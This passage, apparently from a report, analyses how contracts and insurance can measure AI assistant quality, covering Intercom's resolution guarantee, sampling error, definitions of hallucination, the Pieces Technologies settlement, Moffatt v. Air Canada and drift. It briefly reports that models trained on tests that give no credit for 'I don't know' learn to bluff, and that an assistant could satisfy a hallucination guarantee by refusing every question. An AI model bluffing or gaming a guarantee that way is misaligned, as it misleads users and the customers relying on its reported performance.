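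Suppose a company has 250,000 conversations a month. In 40 per cent of them the customer confirms that Fin helped, and in another 30 per cent the customer leaves without saying whether it did. Both count as resolutions, so Fin's resolution rate is 70 per cent and Intercom owes nothing. But if a third of the customers who left had given up, Fin helped in only 60 per cent of conversations, and Intercom would have owed $1 million under a contract that counted only those conversations. Intercom would also have charged $24,750 that month for the 25,000 people who gave up, at its list price of 99 cents per resolution.

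Counting only confirmed resolutions would be unfair to Intercom, because many satisfied customers close the window without confirming that their problem was resolved. A fairer contract could have someone ask a random sample of these silent customers whether it was. Intercom already reports assumed and confirmed resolution rates separately, so the parties could at least see how much of the total is assumed.

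The denominator is also unclear. Faughnan defines the rate as the percentage of conversations that Fin resolves without human involvement, but does not say whether it covers all of the company's conversations or only those in which Fin took part. If Fin takes part in 80 per cent of conversations and resolves 75 per cent of those, its rate is 60 per cent if all conversations are counted and 75 per cent if only Fin's are.

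The published legal terms, Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025), do not mention the 65 per cent promise. They cover a separate offer, under which new customers can get back up to $1 million of their fees within 90 days if they are dissatisfied and have used Fin in at least 250 paid conversations. Intercom's *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee* repeats the promise but does not give a period for measuring the rate. Companies that join the programme presumably sign more detailed terms.

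Intercom set the trigger 11 points below Fin's average resolution rate, which its guarantee page gives as 76 per cent. But an average across thousands of customers is a poor guide to how Fin will perform for a company whose questions are unusually hard. Intercom admits companies to the programme by application.

Both Intercom and the company using Fin can affect the resolution rate. Intercom decides how Fin behaves and what counts as an answer. The company writes the rules for passing conversations to staff, and rules that pass them on sooner lower the rate. A company that was near 65 per cent and wanted the $1 million could tell Fin to hand over at the first sign of annoyance, which would also be a legitimate way to treat its customers. Fini, a rival vendor with its own guarantee, limits this risk by requiring customers to take part in the deployment and share data in good faith. It also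 excludes difficult categories such as fraud reviews and legal escalations.

Even without manipulation, a vendor's definition of success may change during a contract. In *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), Intercom said it would start charging for some conversations that Fin hands to staff, if the customer had set Fin up to do so. It reasoned, sensibly, that Fin may do most of the work before a person approves the result. Intercom left its definition of the resolution rate unchanged, so its bills and its guarantee now use different definitions of success.

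### What ordinary service levels measure

The companies that supply the underlying models promise much less. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed in June 2026, promises 99.5 per cent uptime for most models. Its "error rate" counts only requests that return a server error code, so a wrong answer, such as a returns window of 90 days when the real one is 30, does not count as an error.

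Google counts downtime only when more than 5 per cent of requests fail for at least five minutes in a row. A service that failed 4 per cent of requests all month would count as having no downtime. If Google misses the target, the customer has 30 days to claim and must supply log files as proof. The credit is between 10 and 50 per cent of the monthly bill for the service, so if the retailer pays $8,000 a month, it can get back at most $4,000.

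OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists 99.9 per cent uptime for its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and promises a minimum speed for some older ones. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* makes similar promises to companies that buy capacity in advance. According to the consultancy Redress Compliance, Microsoft's agreement for OpenAI models on Azure also includes 99.9 per cent uptime and, for some customers, a speed target. Neither Google's nor OpenAI's service levels promise that any share of answers will be right.

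A likely reason is that the supplier of a general model does not know what its customers will ask. Google can count server errors without reading the answers, but to promise 95 per cent accuracy it would need to know the right answers to questions about, for example, one retailer's returns policy. Companies such as Intercom, which sell products for narrower tasks, can more easily promise results. The retailer may therefore have a promise about quality from its developer, while the developer has only a promise about uptime from the model's supplier.

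The developer's own insurance may not fill that gap. Armilla's *AI Insurance* notes that ordinary technology policies often exclude guarantees about AI performance as contractual liability. These policies generally cover what a company would owe for its mistakes even without a guarantee, not the extra sums it promised to pay. Armilla has an interest in saying this because it sells an alternative, but Mosaic's product also exists to cover this kind of promise.

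Customers can struggle to verify even a promise about speed. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a customer complained that neither the service's responses nor the usage dashboard gave the figures needed to check whether OpenAI was meeting its target.

### A clause that somebody can measure

A contract about answer quality has to settle more than a contract about uptime. For the retailer's assistant, it might read:

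> Each calendar month, a reviewer approved by both parties will grade 400 conversations, drawn at random from those in which a customer asked about refunds. A conversation passes if every answer in it agrees with the returns policy in force that day. If 93 per cent or fewer pass, the developer will credit the retailer $20,000. This does not apply in a month with fewer than 2,000 such conversations. The reviewer will replace any conversation affected by the retailer's changes to the assistant's instructions.

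The clause covers only refund questions because an average over all the assistant's tasks could hide a serious problem. If refunds make up a tenth of conversations and the assistant gets half of them wrong, it could still be right 95 per cent of the time overall.

It uses a sample of live conversations rather than a fixed set of test questions. A test set makes scores comparable from month to month, but the developer may tune the assistant to those questions, and customers may ask about other things. A live sample reflects what customers experience, but the score can fall even when the assistant has not changed, for instance because a Christmas promotion with complicated return rules brings in harder questions. The parties could use both, basing the credit on the live sample and using the test set to help explain a bad month.

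The reviewer should not work for either party, or should at least grade without knowing how close the month's score is to the trigger. The contract also needs a way to resolve disagreements, such as a second reviewer.

Measuring performance monthly prevents good months from offsetting a very bad one. An assistant that passes 99 per cent of conversations for eleven months and 60 per cent in December averages almost 96 per cent over the year, assuming equal volumes. The minimum volume prevents the developer from being judged on a handful of unusual conversations.

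Exclusions for the customer's changes are reasonable, because the developer should not pay for a badly written instruction that the retailer added. But they are easy to abuse, because retailers change their policies and instructions constantly, and if any change excuses the developer, the guarantee will rarely apply. The specimen clause excludes only the affected conversations, though the parties could still argue about which ones were affected.

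Finally, the clause provides for a fixed credit, so the retailer doesn't have to prove its loss. The parties could instead choose a refund of fees, as Fini does, or compensation for actual losses. They might also give the developer time to fix the problem first, as Armilla's warranty did. This is useful to a buyer who mainly wants a working system, but the buyer bears the losses until the problem is fixed.

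### Bad luck in the sample

Careful wording alone will not cure one weakness in the clause, which is that the number of failures in a sample varies by chance. Suppose the assistant truly gets 95 per cent of refund conversations right. In a sample of 400, the reviewer should find about 20 failures, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) of the square root of 400 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 4.4 failures.

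A score of 93 per cent or lower means at least 28 failures. The chance of that is 4.8 per cent, or about one month in twenty. The chance of avoiding it in all twelve months of a year is 0.952 to the twelfth power, or about 55 per cent. The developer therefore has a 45 per cent chance of owing at least one credit in a year when its system did exactly what it should. At $20,000 each, false triggers would cost it about $11,500 a year on average, which it will presumably add to the price.

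The table compares this trigger with some alternatives. The last column gives the chance of catching a real decline to 92 per cent in any one month.

| Monthly sample | Developer pays if the score is | False trigger in a month (true rate 95%) | At least one false trigger in a year | Catches a fall to 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | below 95% | 44% | over 99% | 99% |
| 400 | 93% or lower | 4.8% | 45% | 79% |
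| 400 | 92% or lower | 0.7% | 8% | 53% |
| 1,600 | 94% or lower | 4.1% | 39% | over 99% |
| 1,600 | 93% or lower | 0.03% | 0.4% | 94% |

If a contract promises 95 per cent and requires payment whenever the monthly sample falls below 95 per cent, a developer who delivers exactly 95 per cent will have to pay in about half of all months. This is the most natural wording, and it heavily favours the customer. Most contracts need a tolerance band, a gap between the promised figure and the one that triggers payment.

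Widening the band helps the developer but hurts the customer. With a trigger at 92 per cent, false alarms are rare, but the customer will miss a real fall to 92 per cent almost half the time. Requiring two bad months in a row has a similar effect. With a trigger at 93 per cent, it cuts the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 2 per cent, but the customer has to use a faulty assistant for longer before receiving anything.

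A larger sample is better for both sides if the system is either sound or clearly faulty. With 1,600 conversations and a trigger at 93 per cent, the developer almost never pays a credit by chance, and the retailer catches 94 per cent of falls to 92 per cent. But if a reviewer costs $2 per conversation, the monthly grading bill rises from $800 to $3,200, which is worth paying only if the credit or the potential losses are large enough.

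But the larger sample also makes it safer for the developer to run a system that is slightly worse than promised. A developer who promised 95 per cent but delivers 94 would pay in 23 per cent of months with the smaller sample, and in only 5 per cent with the larger one. The customer should therefore move the trigger closer to the promise, say to 94 per cent, and accept roughly the same number of false alarms as before.

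A proof-of-loss requirement like Mosaic's does not eliminate chance. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time causes some losses every month, so the customer will usually have losses to show when the sample happens to show poor performance.

The parties could avoid sampling by having another AI model grade every conversation. Intercom's resolution rate is already measured on this scale. With 250,000 conversations, chance alone would typically move a 65 per cent rate by only about a tenth of a point. The grader's mistakes would then matter more than chance. If it wrongly failed 2 per cent of good conversations and missed 10 per cent of bad ones, an assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time would score 93.6 per cent. With a trigger of 94 per cent, the developer would owe a credit nearly every month. Grading more conversations would not help, because the grader would repeat the same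 mistakes. The parties would need to have people check a sample of its grades and to agree on what makes an answer wrong.

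## Hallucination

The parties have to agree on what makes an answer wrong before anyone can count wrong answers. Vendors and insurers often use the word "hallucination", which comes from AI research and has no settled meaning there. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues examined papers with the word in their titles from five leading conferences, and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one thought researchers should separate hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty, though only four said their own work had done so.

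### False, unsupported, confident or invented

In everyday use, a hallucination is a false statement about the world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call hallucinations "plausible falsehoods" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A contract that defined hallucination this way would make the developer pay for a false answer whatever caused it.

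Researchers who study summaries usually use "hallucination" to mean a statement that the source document does not support, even if the statement is true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace this meaning to machine translation, where the word first described translations unrelated to the original text. In their example, a model reads a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies, correctly but contrary to the passage, that he is fictional and has no real address.

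Of the retailer's 400 wrongful refunds, 250 happened because the assistant accurately repeated an outdated returns page. At $120 each, the developer would owe $30,000 for them if the contract defines a hallucination as a false statement, and nothing if it defines it as an unsupported one. The narrower meaning suits a contract between these two companies, because the retailer writes the page and the developer cannot check it. But a false statement can mislead a customer even when it matches the retailer's page, so a retailer buying liability insurance needs the broader meaning.

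Other definitions require the false output to be stated confidently. NIST, the US government's standards agency, prefers the word "confabulation", which its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". NIST extends the term to outputs that diverge from the prompt or other input, or that contradict earlier statements in the same context. It does not say whether those outputs must also be confident, so a contract that copied the whole passage would leave it unclear whether a hesitant misreading of a document counts as confabulation.

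Kim and colleagues count an answer as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty, because a reader who sees no sign of doubt has no cue to check. If a contract used this definition, a developer could escape liability by printing "I may be mistaken" under every answer. The drafter should specify that only a warning about the particular statement counts as expressing uncertainty.

The narrowest definition covers only what the model made up, not what it got wrong in other ways. Stanford University (2026) seems to have used the word this way when it reported feedback on 100 AI-written hospital discharge summaries. According to the feedback, 25 per cent of the summaries had omissions, 20 per cent had inaccuracies and 2 per cent had hallucinations. A vendor that had promised hallucinations in at most 5 per cent of summaries would have stayed within that limit, but would have far exceeded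 it if inaccuracies also counted. It is also hard to prove whether an error is an inaccuracy or a hallucination. If a patient takes 5 mg of a drug and the summary says 50 mg, the parties cannot tell from the log whether the model misread the dose or made one up.

Insurers' own descriptions tend to be broad. In its report on the liability policy from Armilla and the insurer Chaucer, Insurance Journal described hallucinations as "false or misleading AI outputs". This description doesn't require confidence or a source document, and "misleading" can cover a true statement that leaves the wrong impression. The policy itself may define the word differently.

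Some research definitions would not work in a contract. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework in which a fact is any statement that belongs to the distribution of documents behind the training data. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. This definition helps in proving theorems, but under it the retailer's assistant would be hallucinating each time it correctly told a customer when her parcel would arrive.

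### "Hallucination-free" legal research

A dispute over legal research tools shows how much the definition of hallucination can change a result. By early 2024, legal publishers were selling AI tools that fetch real cases and statutes for the model to read before it answers. Some marketing promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said the method cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

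*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions and found that each tool hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Lexis+ AI answered 65 per cent of the questions accurately, while Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool answered 42 per cent accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the others.

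These figures depend on counting an answer as hallucinated if it makes a false statement or falsely claims that a source supports a statement. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that this definition is broader than some people's, because it includes citing a real source that is irrelevant or contradicts the answer. LexisNexis disputed the result, and its chief product officer told Law360 that the company's own data suggested a much lower rate (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*).

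Both sides could have been right by their own definitions. "Hallucination-free citations" can mean only that every cited case exists. A law firm whose warranty used those words might have lost a claim over an answer that cited a real case for a point the court never decided. That error is arguably worse for a lawyer, because looking up the case name will not reveal it.

The rates are now mainly of historical interest. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about them because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI reported that ChatGPT and three newer legal tools had outscored lawyers on a set of research questions, though neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part.

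The study also found that Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60 per cent of questions. An assistant could meet a guarantee against hallucination by refusing every question, so the guarantee also needs a promise about how many questions the assistant will answer.

The opposite mistake, giving no credit for "I don't know", is more common. Kalai and colleagues found it in nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined. A guess can only help a model's score on such tests, and they argue that developers who optimise for them end up with models that bluff. A service level that counts an honest "I don't know" as a failed conversation creates the same incentive.

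"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests that tests state a confidence threshold and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the penalty is 9 points. A contract for an AI assistant could use the same rule by paying the developer $1 for each correct answer and deducting $9 for each wrong one. If the assistant is 60 per cent sure, answering loses the developer $3 on average, so the assistant should hand the question to staff. At 95 per cent, answering earns the developer 50 cents on average.

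### Hard cases

The table applies the definitions to cases that a claims handler could expect to meet. The last column uses the insurers' phrase.

| Case | False about the world | Unsupported by the source | Confidently false | Invented | "False or misleading" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statement with no support in the source | No | Yes | No | Disputable | Probably not |
| Faithful summary of a false document | Usually | No | Usually | No | Yes |
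| Outdated fact | Yes | Only if the source is current | Yes | No | Yes |
| True claim, with a real citation that does not support it | Disputable | Yes | Disputable | Probably not | Yes |
| Answer that accepts the user's false premise | Yes | Disputable | Yes | Disputable | Yes |
| Wrong answer with a specific warning | Yes | Usually | No | Disputable | Disputable |
| Omission | No | No | No | No | Disputable |

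Suppose the assistant summarises a customer's complaint for staff and adds that she lives in Ontario, which is true but which she never said. Nobody will sue over this, so a liability policy can ignore it. A service level should probably count it, because an assistant that adds details the customer never gave will sooner or later add a wrong one.

A summary of a false document can still be true if it attributes the claims to the document. If a report contains the false claim that sales rose, "according to the report, sales rose" is true, but "sales rose" is false.

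A contract's definition of hallucination needs to state the date as of which an answer is judged, because correct answers can become outdated. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer in which Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, although the Supreme Court had overruled that test in 2022. The answer would have been right a few years earlier. The specimen clause for the refund assistant avoided this problem by referring to the returns policy "in force that day".

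When a user's question contains a falsehood, the developer can argue that the user introduced it. One question in the legal study contained the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. Ask Practical Law AI did not correct it and added more false information. Under a source-based definition, the developer could even say that the question was part of the source. The contract should treat a premise as the assistant's own statement once the assistant repeats it.

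Nearly every definition of hallucination leaves out omissions, which can be serious. In the Stanford feedback, a physician rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm. The summary correctly said that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral drugs were a precaution for an unrelated condition. No severe harm was reported for any summary, so this omission seems to have been the worst error in the set. A guarantee against hallucination would not have covered it.

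Liu and colleagues offer the most useful framework for drafting contracts, although they wrote it for researchers who design tests. They ask anyone who uses the word "hallucination" to specify which source determines what is true, what information the system had access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. For the retailer, the returns policy in force would determine what is true, and the assistant had access to the pages the retailer had supplied. The policy would take precedence over those pages, and the pages over anything a customer claimed. The parties could then agree that the retailer bears the loss when it never supplied the right page.

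The framework also puts claims that nobody can evaluate in a third category, between true and false, and does not count them as hallucinations. It does not count bad decisions either. For example, an assistant hallucinates if it claims to have pressed a button that does not exist, but not if it reads the purchase date correctly and still issues a refund after the deadline. A clause that mentions only hallucination would not cover the second mistake.

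Kim and colleagues propose a test that distinguishes two kinds of error, though it may not settle who should pay for them. The tester asks the model the same question in about ten different wordings. If any wording produces the right answer, the model had access to the knowledge but used it inconsistently. They call this error a semantic illusion, and a change to the prompt may fix it. If every answer is confidently wrong, they call the error a confabulation, and the model probably needs new information. NIST uses "confabulation" for any confidently stated falsehood, so a contract that uses the term should define it.

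The test would help engineers more than a court. Further rewording of a question can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so a party that wants the second label can keep rewording. Under the formal definition, if no wording produces the right answer but one makes the model express doubt, the question falls under "uncertainty" and no longer counts as a hallucination. If the model expressed doubt in a later test, the developer could therefore avoid paying a customer who had received a confident falsehood. Kim and colleagues present the labels as diagnostics, which is the safer use.

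### Pieces Technologies and one in 100,000

The best-known dispute over an advertised hallucination rate began with an announcement by Pieces Technologies (2023), a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records. In August 2023, the company said that it had produced more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1 per cent, and that it guaranteed its low hallucination rate by contract. The announcement's first bullet point gave the rate as "<.001" and omitted the word "severe".

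The advertised figure later fell to a hundredth of its earlier value. A press release from the Texas Attorney General (2024) quotes a severe hallucination rate of "<1 per 100,000". The two figures are easy to confuse because the earlier one, .001, is one in 1,000, while 0.001 per cent is one in 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* also lists a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 per cent, the same figure as for severe hallucinations.

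At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time. The Attorney General alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived those hospitals, but the press release did not give a corrected rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, so no court decided whether the figures were accurate.

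The assurance requires Pieces to disclose clearly what any advertised metric means and how Pieces calculated it. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* adds that Pieces must tell customers about the data and models behind its products, their intended uses and their known limitations. These duties last five years, but the Attorney General can lift them after one if Pieces asks. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that a breach would be prima facie evidence of a violation of Texas consumer law, which is sufficient proof unless Pieces rebuts it. That law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024).

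Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that its rates were based on an independently developed severity scale, and that there was no industry-wide scale for hallucinations in such summaries. If so, a hospital could not have known what the rates meant without seeing the scale. Accounts of the settlement also define "hallucination" differently. According to the HIPAA Journal, Pieces used the word for incorrect or misleading outputs, while Privacy World explains it as false content stated confidently.

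Disclosing the method matters because a rate this low is extremely hard to establish. Suppose reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe error. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. By the usual convention, the reviewers can rule out any rate that would produce this result less than 5 per cent of the time, which means any rate above roughly 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). To support a claim of less than one in 100,000, they would therefore have to review about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. If they found one, they would need to review about 474,000 in total.

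Even an honest company could easily fail this test. If its true rate were one severe error in 200,000 summaries, half the advertised rate, it would still have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one among 300,000 summaries.

Pieces had enough summaries, having announced more than 5.4 million by the time of the settlement, but reviewing them takes a long time. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* reports a study in which a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI summary. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work. Checking only for severe errors would be faster, but at five minutes each it would still take 25,000 hours. A company could instead count the errors that doctors report, but errors that nobody noticed would then improve its score.

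A hospital is better off with a less impressive severe-error rate that it can test. Supporting the rate Pieces advertised in 2023, one in 1,000, would take only about 3,000 summaries with no severe error.

### What to divide by

A rate of "one per 100,000" also doesn't specify what the 100,000 units are. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 summaries of 20 statements each. Reviewers find 60 unsupported statements, spread over 50 summaries. Five of the 60 are severe, each in a different summary.

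| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with any unsupported statement | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| Summaries with a severe unsupported statement | 5 / 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Unsupported statements | 60 / 20,000 | 0.3% |
| Severe unsupported statements | 5 / 20,000 | 0.025% |

All four rates are accurate, but the highest is 200 times the lowest. If the contract promised "a hallucination rate below 1 per cent", the vendor would choose any of the lower three and the hospital would choose the highest.

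Rates per statement are also easier to manipulate. If the vendor doubled the number of statements in every summary by adding obvious facts, such as the patient's age and the name of the ward, the share of unsupported statements would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 per cent, even though the number of errors stayed the same. The parties could also disagree about what counts as one statement, because "she takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation" contains at least two claims. For most buyers the summary is the better unit, since a doctor reads and acts on the whole document, although a summary with ten errors then counts the same as a summary with one.

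Two rates from the same study may not be comparable either. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had clinicians check AI-written notes of medical consultations. TORTUS, the company behind the study, reports that the AI hallucinated 1.5 per cent of the content of the notes and omitted 3.5 per cent of the content of the transcripts. The notes had 12,999 sentences and the transcripts 49,590, so there were about 190 hallucinations and 1,700 omissions. Omissions were therefore nearly nine times as common, although their rate was only a little more than twice as high.

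The clinicians rated 44 per cent of the hallucinations as clinically significant, against 17 per cent of the omissions. But omissions were much more common, so there were roughly 290 significant omissions and 85 significant hallucinations. A hospital whose contract covered only hallucinations would have had no remedy for most of the clinically significant errors.

### When graders disagree

All of these rates depend on graders correctly identifying which statements are unsupported and which are severe. In the legal research study, two graders labelled a sample of answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, and they agreed on about 85 per cent of them. This is a good result for difficult questions, but if a guarantee depends on a difference of two or three percentage points, the choice of grader could determine who pays.

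Severity is even harder to judge. A physician thought the antibiotics summary was likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers decided that it posed no risk. Under a guarantee based on the number of harmful errors, whether the summary counted as a failure would depend on whom the contract appointed to assess it.

A contract could adopt a written guide for grading the claims in AI output, such as the one used by Abridge, which makes software that drafts clinical notes. Abridge grades each claim's support on a five-level scale: directly supported, reasonable inference, questionable inference, unmentioned and contradicted. It grades the severity of unsupported claims on a separate three-level scale. The contract could state the level on each scale at which payment begins. The parties would still argue about whether an inference was reasonable, but they would be using the same definitions.

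AI graders cost much less, but they have done poorly on difficult cases. Even the best detectors were right only about half the time on FaithBench, a 2025 test made up of summaries that automatic detectors had disagreed about. Newer models probably do better, and most summaries are easier to judge than these.

A high agreement figure can also mislead when errors are rare. In the hospital's sample, 60 of the 20,000 statements are unsupported. An AI grader that caught 90 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would flag 54 unsupported statements and 199 supported ones. The measured error rate would be about 1.3 per cent, when the true rate is 0.3 per cent. The grader would still label 99 per cent of the statements correctly, slightly fewer than the 99.7 per cent it would get right by flagging nothing.

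Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The AI grader in this example scores only 0.34, so a contract that requires its graders to agree "95 per cent of the time" sets a low standard. It would be better to have a person check everything the AI grader flags, here 253 of the 20,000 statements, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors the grader missed.

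### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A person who relied on a chatbot's wrong answer may not have to prove any of this. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. In fact, Air Canada did not allow applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page of the airline's website with the correct policy. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

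The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. In February 2024 it found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the statement was inaccurate, that the airline had failed to take reasonable care, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

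The tribunal did not need the concept of hallucination to decide the case, and Air Canada did not tell it what kind of program the chatbot was. It would be hard to say whether the chatbot had invented something, because the discount was real and only the deadline for claiming it was wrong.

The decision does not bind other courts, but the legal test it applied long predates chatbots. A policy that covers the airline's liability for negligent misrepresentation could therefore pay such a claim without defining hallucination. If the policy covers only hallucinations, the airline could lose to its passenger and then have to prove to its insurer that the error was a hallucination, which the passenger never had to prove.

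## Drift

An AI assistant that answered a question correctly in March may get it wrong in June. Insurers call this drift and usually describe it as a decline in performance over time. *AI hallucinations cover launched in first wave of new insurance products* (Wallens, 2025) describes Armilla's cover in almost those words. Munich Re's *aiSelf*, a sales page for companies that use AI, offers cover for "drift" without defining it.

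Neither description specifies what has changed, though that usually determines who should pay. Customers may be asking harder questions, the correct answers may have changed, or somebody may have altered the assistant.

### Three ways to fall from 95 to 85

Suppose the retailer's assistant got 95 per cent of refund questions right in March and gets 85 per cent right in June, the same fall as in Armilla's example. Write *X* for the question a customer asks, *Y* for the correct answer, and *f*(*x*) for the assistant's answer to a particular question *x*. Ignoring random variation between runs,

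> accuracy = Σ P(*x*) × P(*Y* = *f*(*x*) | *x*)

Accuracy is the sum, over all possible questions, of the share of customers who ask each question multiplied by the chance that the assistant answers it correctly. Accuracy can therefore fall because of a change in the mix of questions, P(*X*), in the relation between questions and correct answers, P(*Y*|*X*), or in the assistant, *f*.

Statisticians call a change in P(*X*) covariate shift. Suppose the assistant gets 98 per cent of simple questions right and 78 per cent of complicated ones. If 15 per cent of questions are complicated, it is right 95 per cent of the time. If a promotion with awkward return rules raises that share to 65 per cent, accuracy falls to 85 per cent, even though the assistant handles each type of question as well as before.

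Concept drift is a change in P(*Y*|*X*). Suppose the retailer adopts a new returns policy, and in 10 of every 100 conversations the assistant's previously correct answer becomes wrong. Accuracy again drops to 85 per cent, even though customers ask the same questions and get the same answers.

The assistant itself changes from *f* to *f*′ if the developer moves it to a new model that gets only 85 per cent of the same questions right.

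The developer should presumably pay for the new model's mistakes. The retailer should bear the cost of its own policy change, at least until it has told the developer. Losses from the promotion are harder to assign, because the retailer chose to run it but could reasonably expect an assistant sold for refund questions to handle it. An insurer that promises to cover "a decline in performance" without qualification has covered all three.

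Technical definitions can also cause problems. In the Munich Re slides, Prosiegel defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs between training and production. This could be present on an assistant's first day, if real customers ask harder questions than the ones it was built on, even though its performance would never decline. The slides define concept drift as a change "in unforeseen ways", which might exclude a new returns policy that the retailer had planned for months.

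Wallens lists six causes of drift. Three are changes in real-world data, changes in the relation between inputs and outputs, and the unintended consequences of updates. Two others, a model relying on its own outputs and the spread of AI-written text online, mainly do harm during training. They would normally reach the retailer's assistant only through an update, which is the event a party could prove. The last, "the model's own internal mechanisms", is so vague that it could cover almost any cause.

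Wallens adds that earlier AI insurance often did not cover losses from drift. A policyholder with Armilla's cover would want its loss classified as drift, but if a policy excludes drift, it is the insurer who would want that classification.

### A test made only of primes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported a widely shared measurement of drift that turned out to depend on the choice of test questions. The paper compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6 per cent to 2.4 per cent. The average response shrank from 821 characters to about four because the June version did not follow an instruction to reason step by step and usually just answered "No". GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent over the same months.

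Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so the right answer was always "yes". They then tried 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it was not. Even when the March version listed the possible divisors, it generally did not check them. GPT-4's default answer had changed, but the test gave no evidence that it had lost a skill.

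Suppose a developer had guaranteed a score of 95 per cent on those 500 questions, with a $20,000 credit for anything lower. The March version would have passed with 488 correct answers, but the June version would have got only 12, and the developer would have owed the credit. On a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, both versions would have scored about 50 per cent, so nobody would have guaranteed 95 per cent. If the guarantee had been based on the March score on that test, the developer would have paid little or nothing.

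The developer might even have paid for a change that improved accuracy. The test covered numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and only about one in nine whole numbers in that range is prime. If each version had answered "prime" as often for other numbers as it did for primes, accuracy on numbers chosen at random from that range would have risen from about 13 per cent to about 87 per cent. The real gain would have been smaller, since the March version presumably classified even numbers correctly.

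Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capabilities, which come from long and expensive initial training, and its behaviour, which developers regularly adjust through cheaper fine-tuning. The study's coding test illustrates the difference. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52 to 10 per cent, apparently because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the code would have worked without the marks.

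If a business had fed those answers straight into another program, that program would have broken, even if GPT-4 could code as well as ever. So the trigger should depend on behaviour, which is what the customer receives. Capability matters more for the remedy. If the developer can restore the old results by rewording a prompt or deleting the marks, it is fair to allow a few days for that. If no prompt works, the customer needs another model or a refund.

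The comparison would be hard to repeat today. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 shut down in March 2026 and lists October 2026 as the shutdown date for the June version. A party that expects a dispute should therefore keep the model's answers as well as the questions.

### Declines that the provider's tests missed

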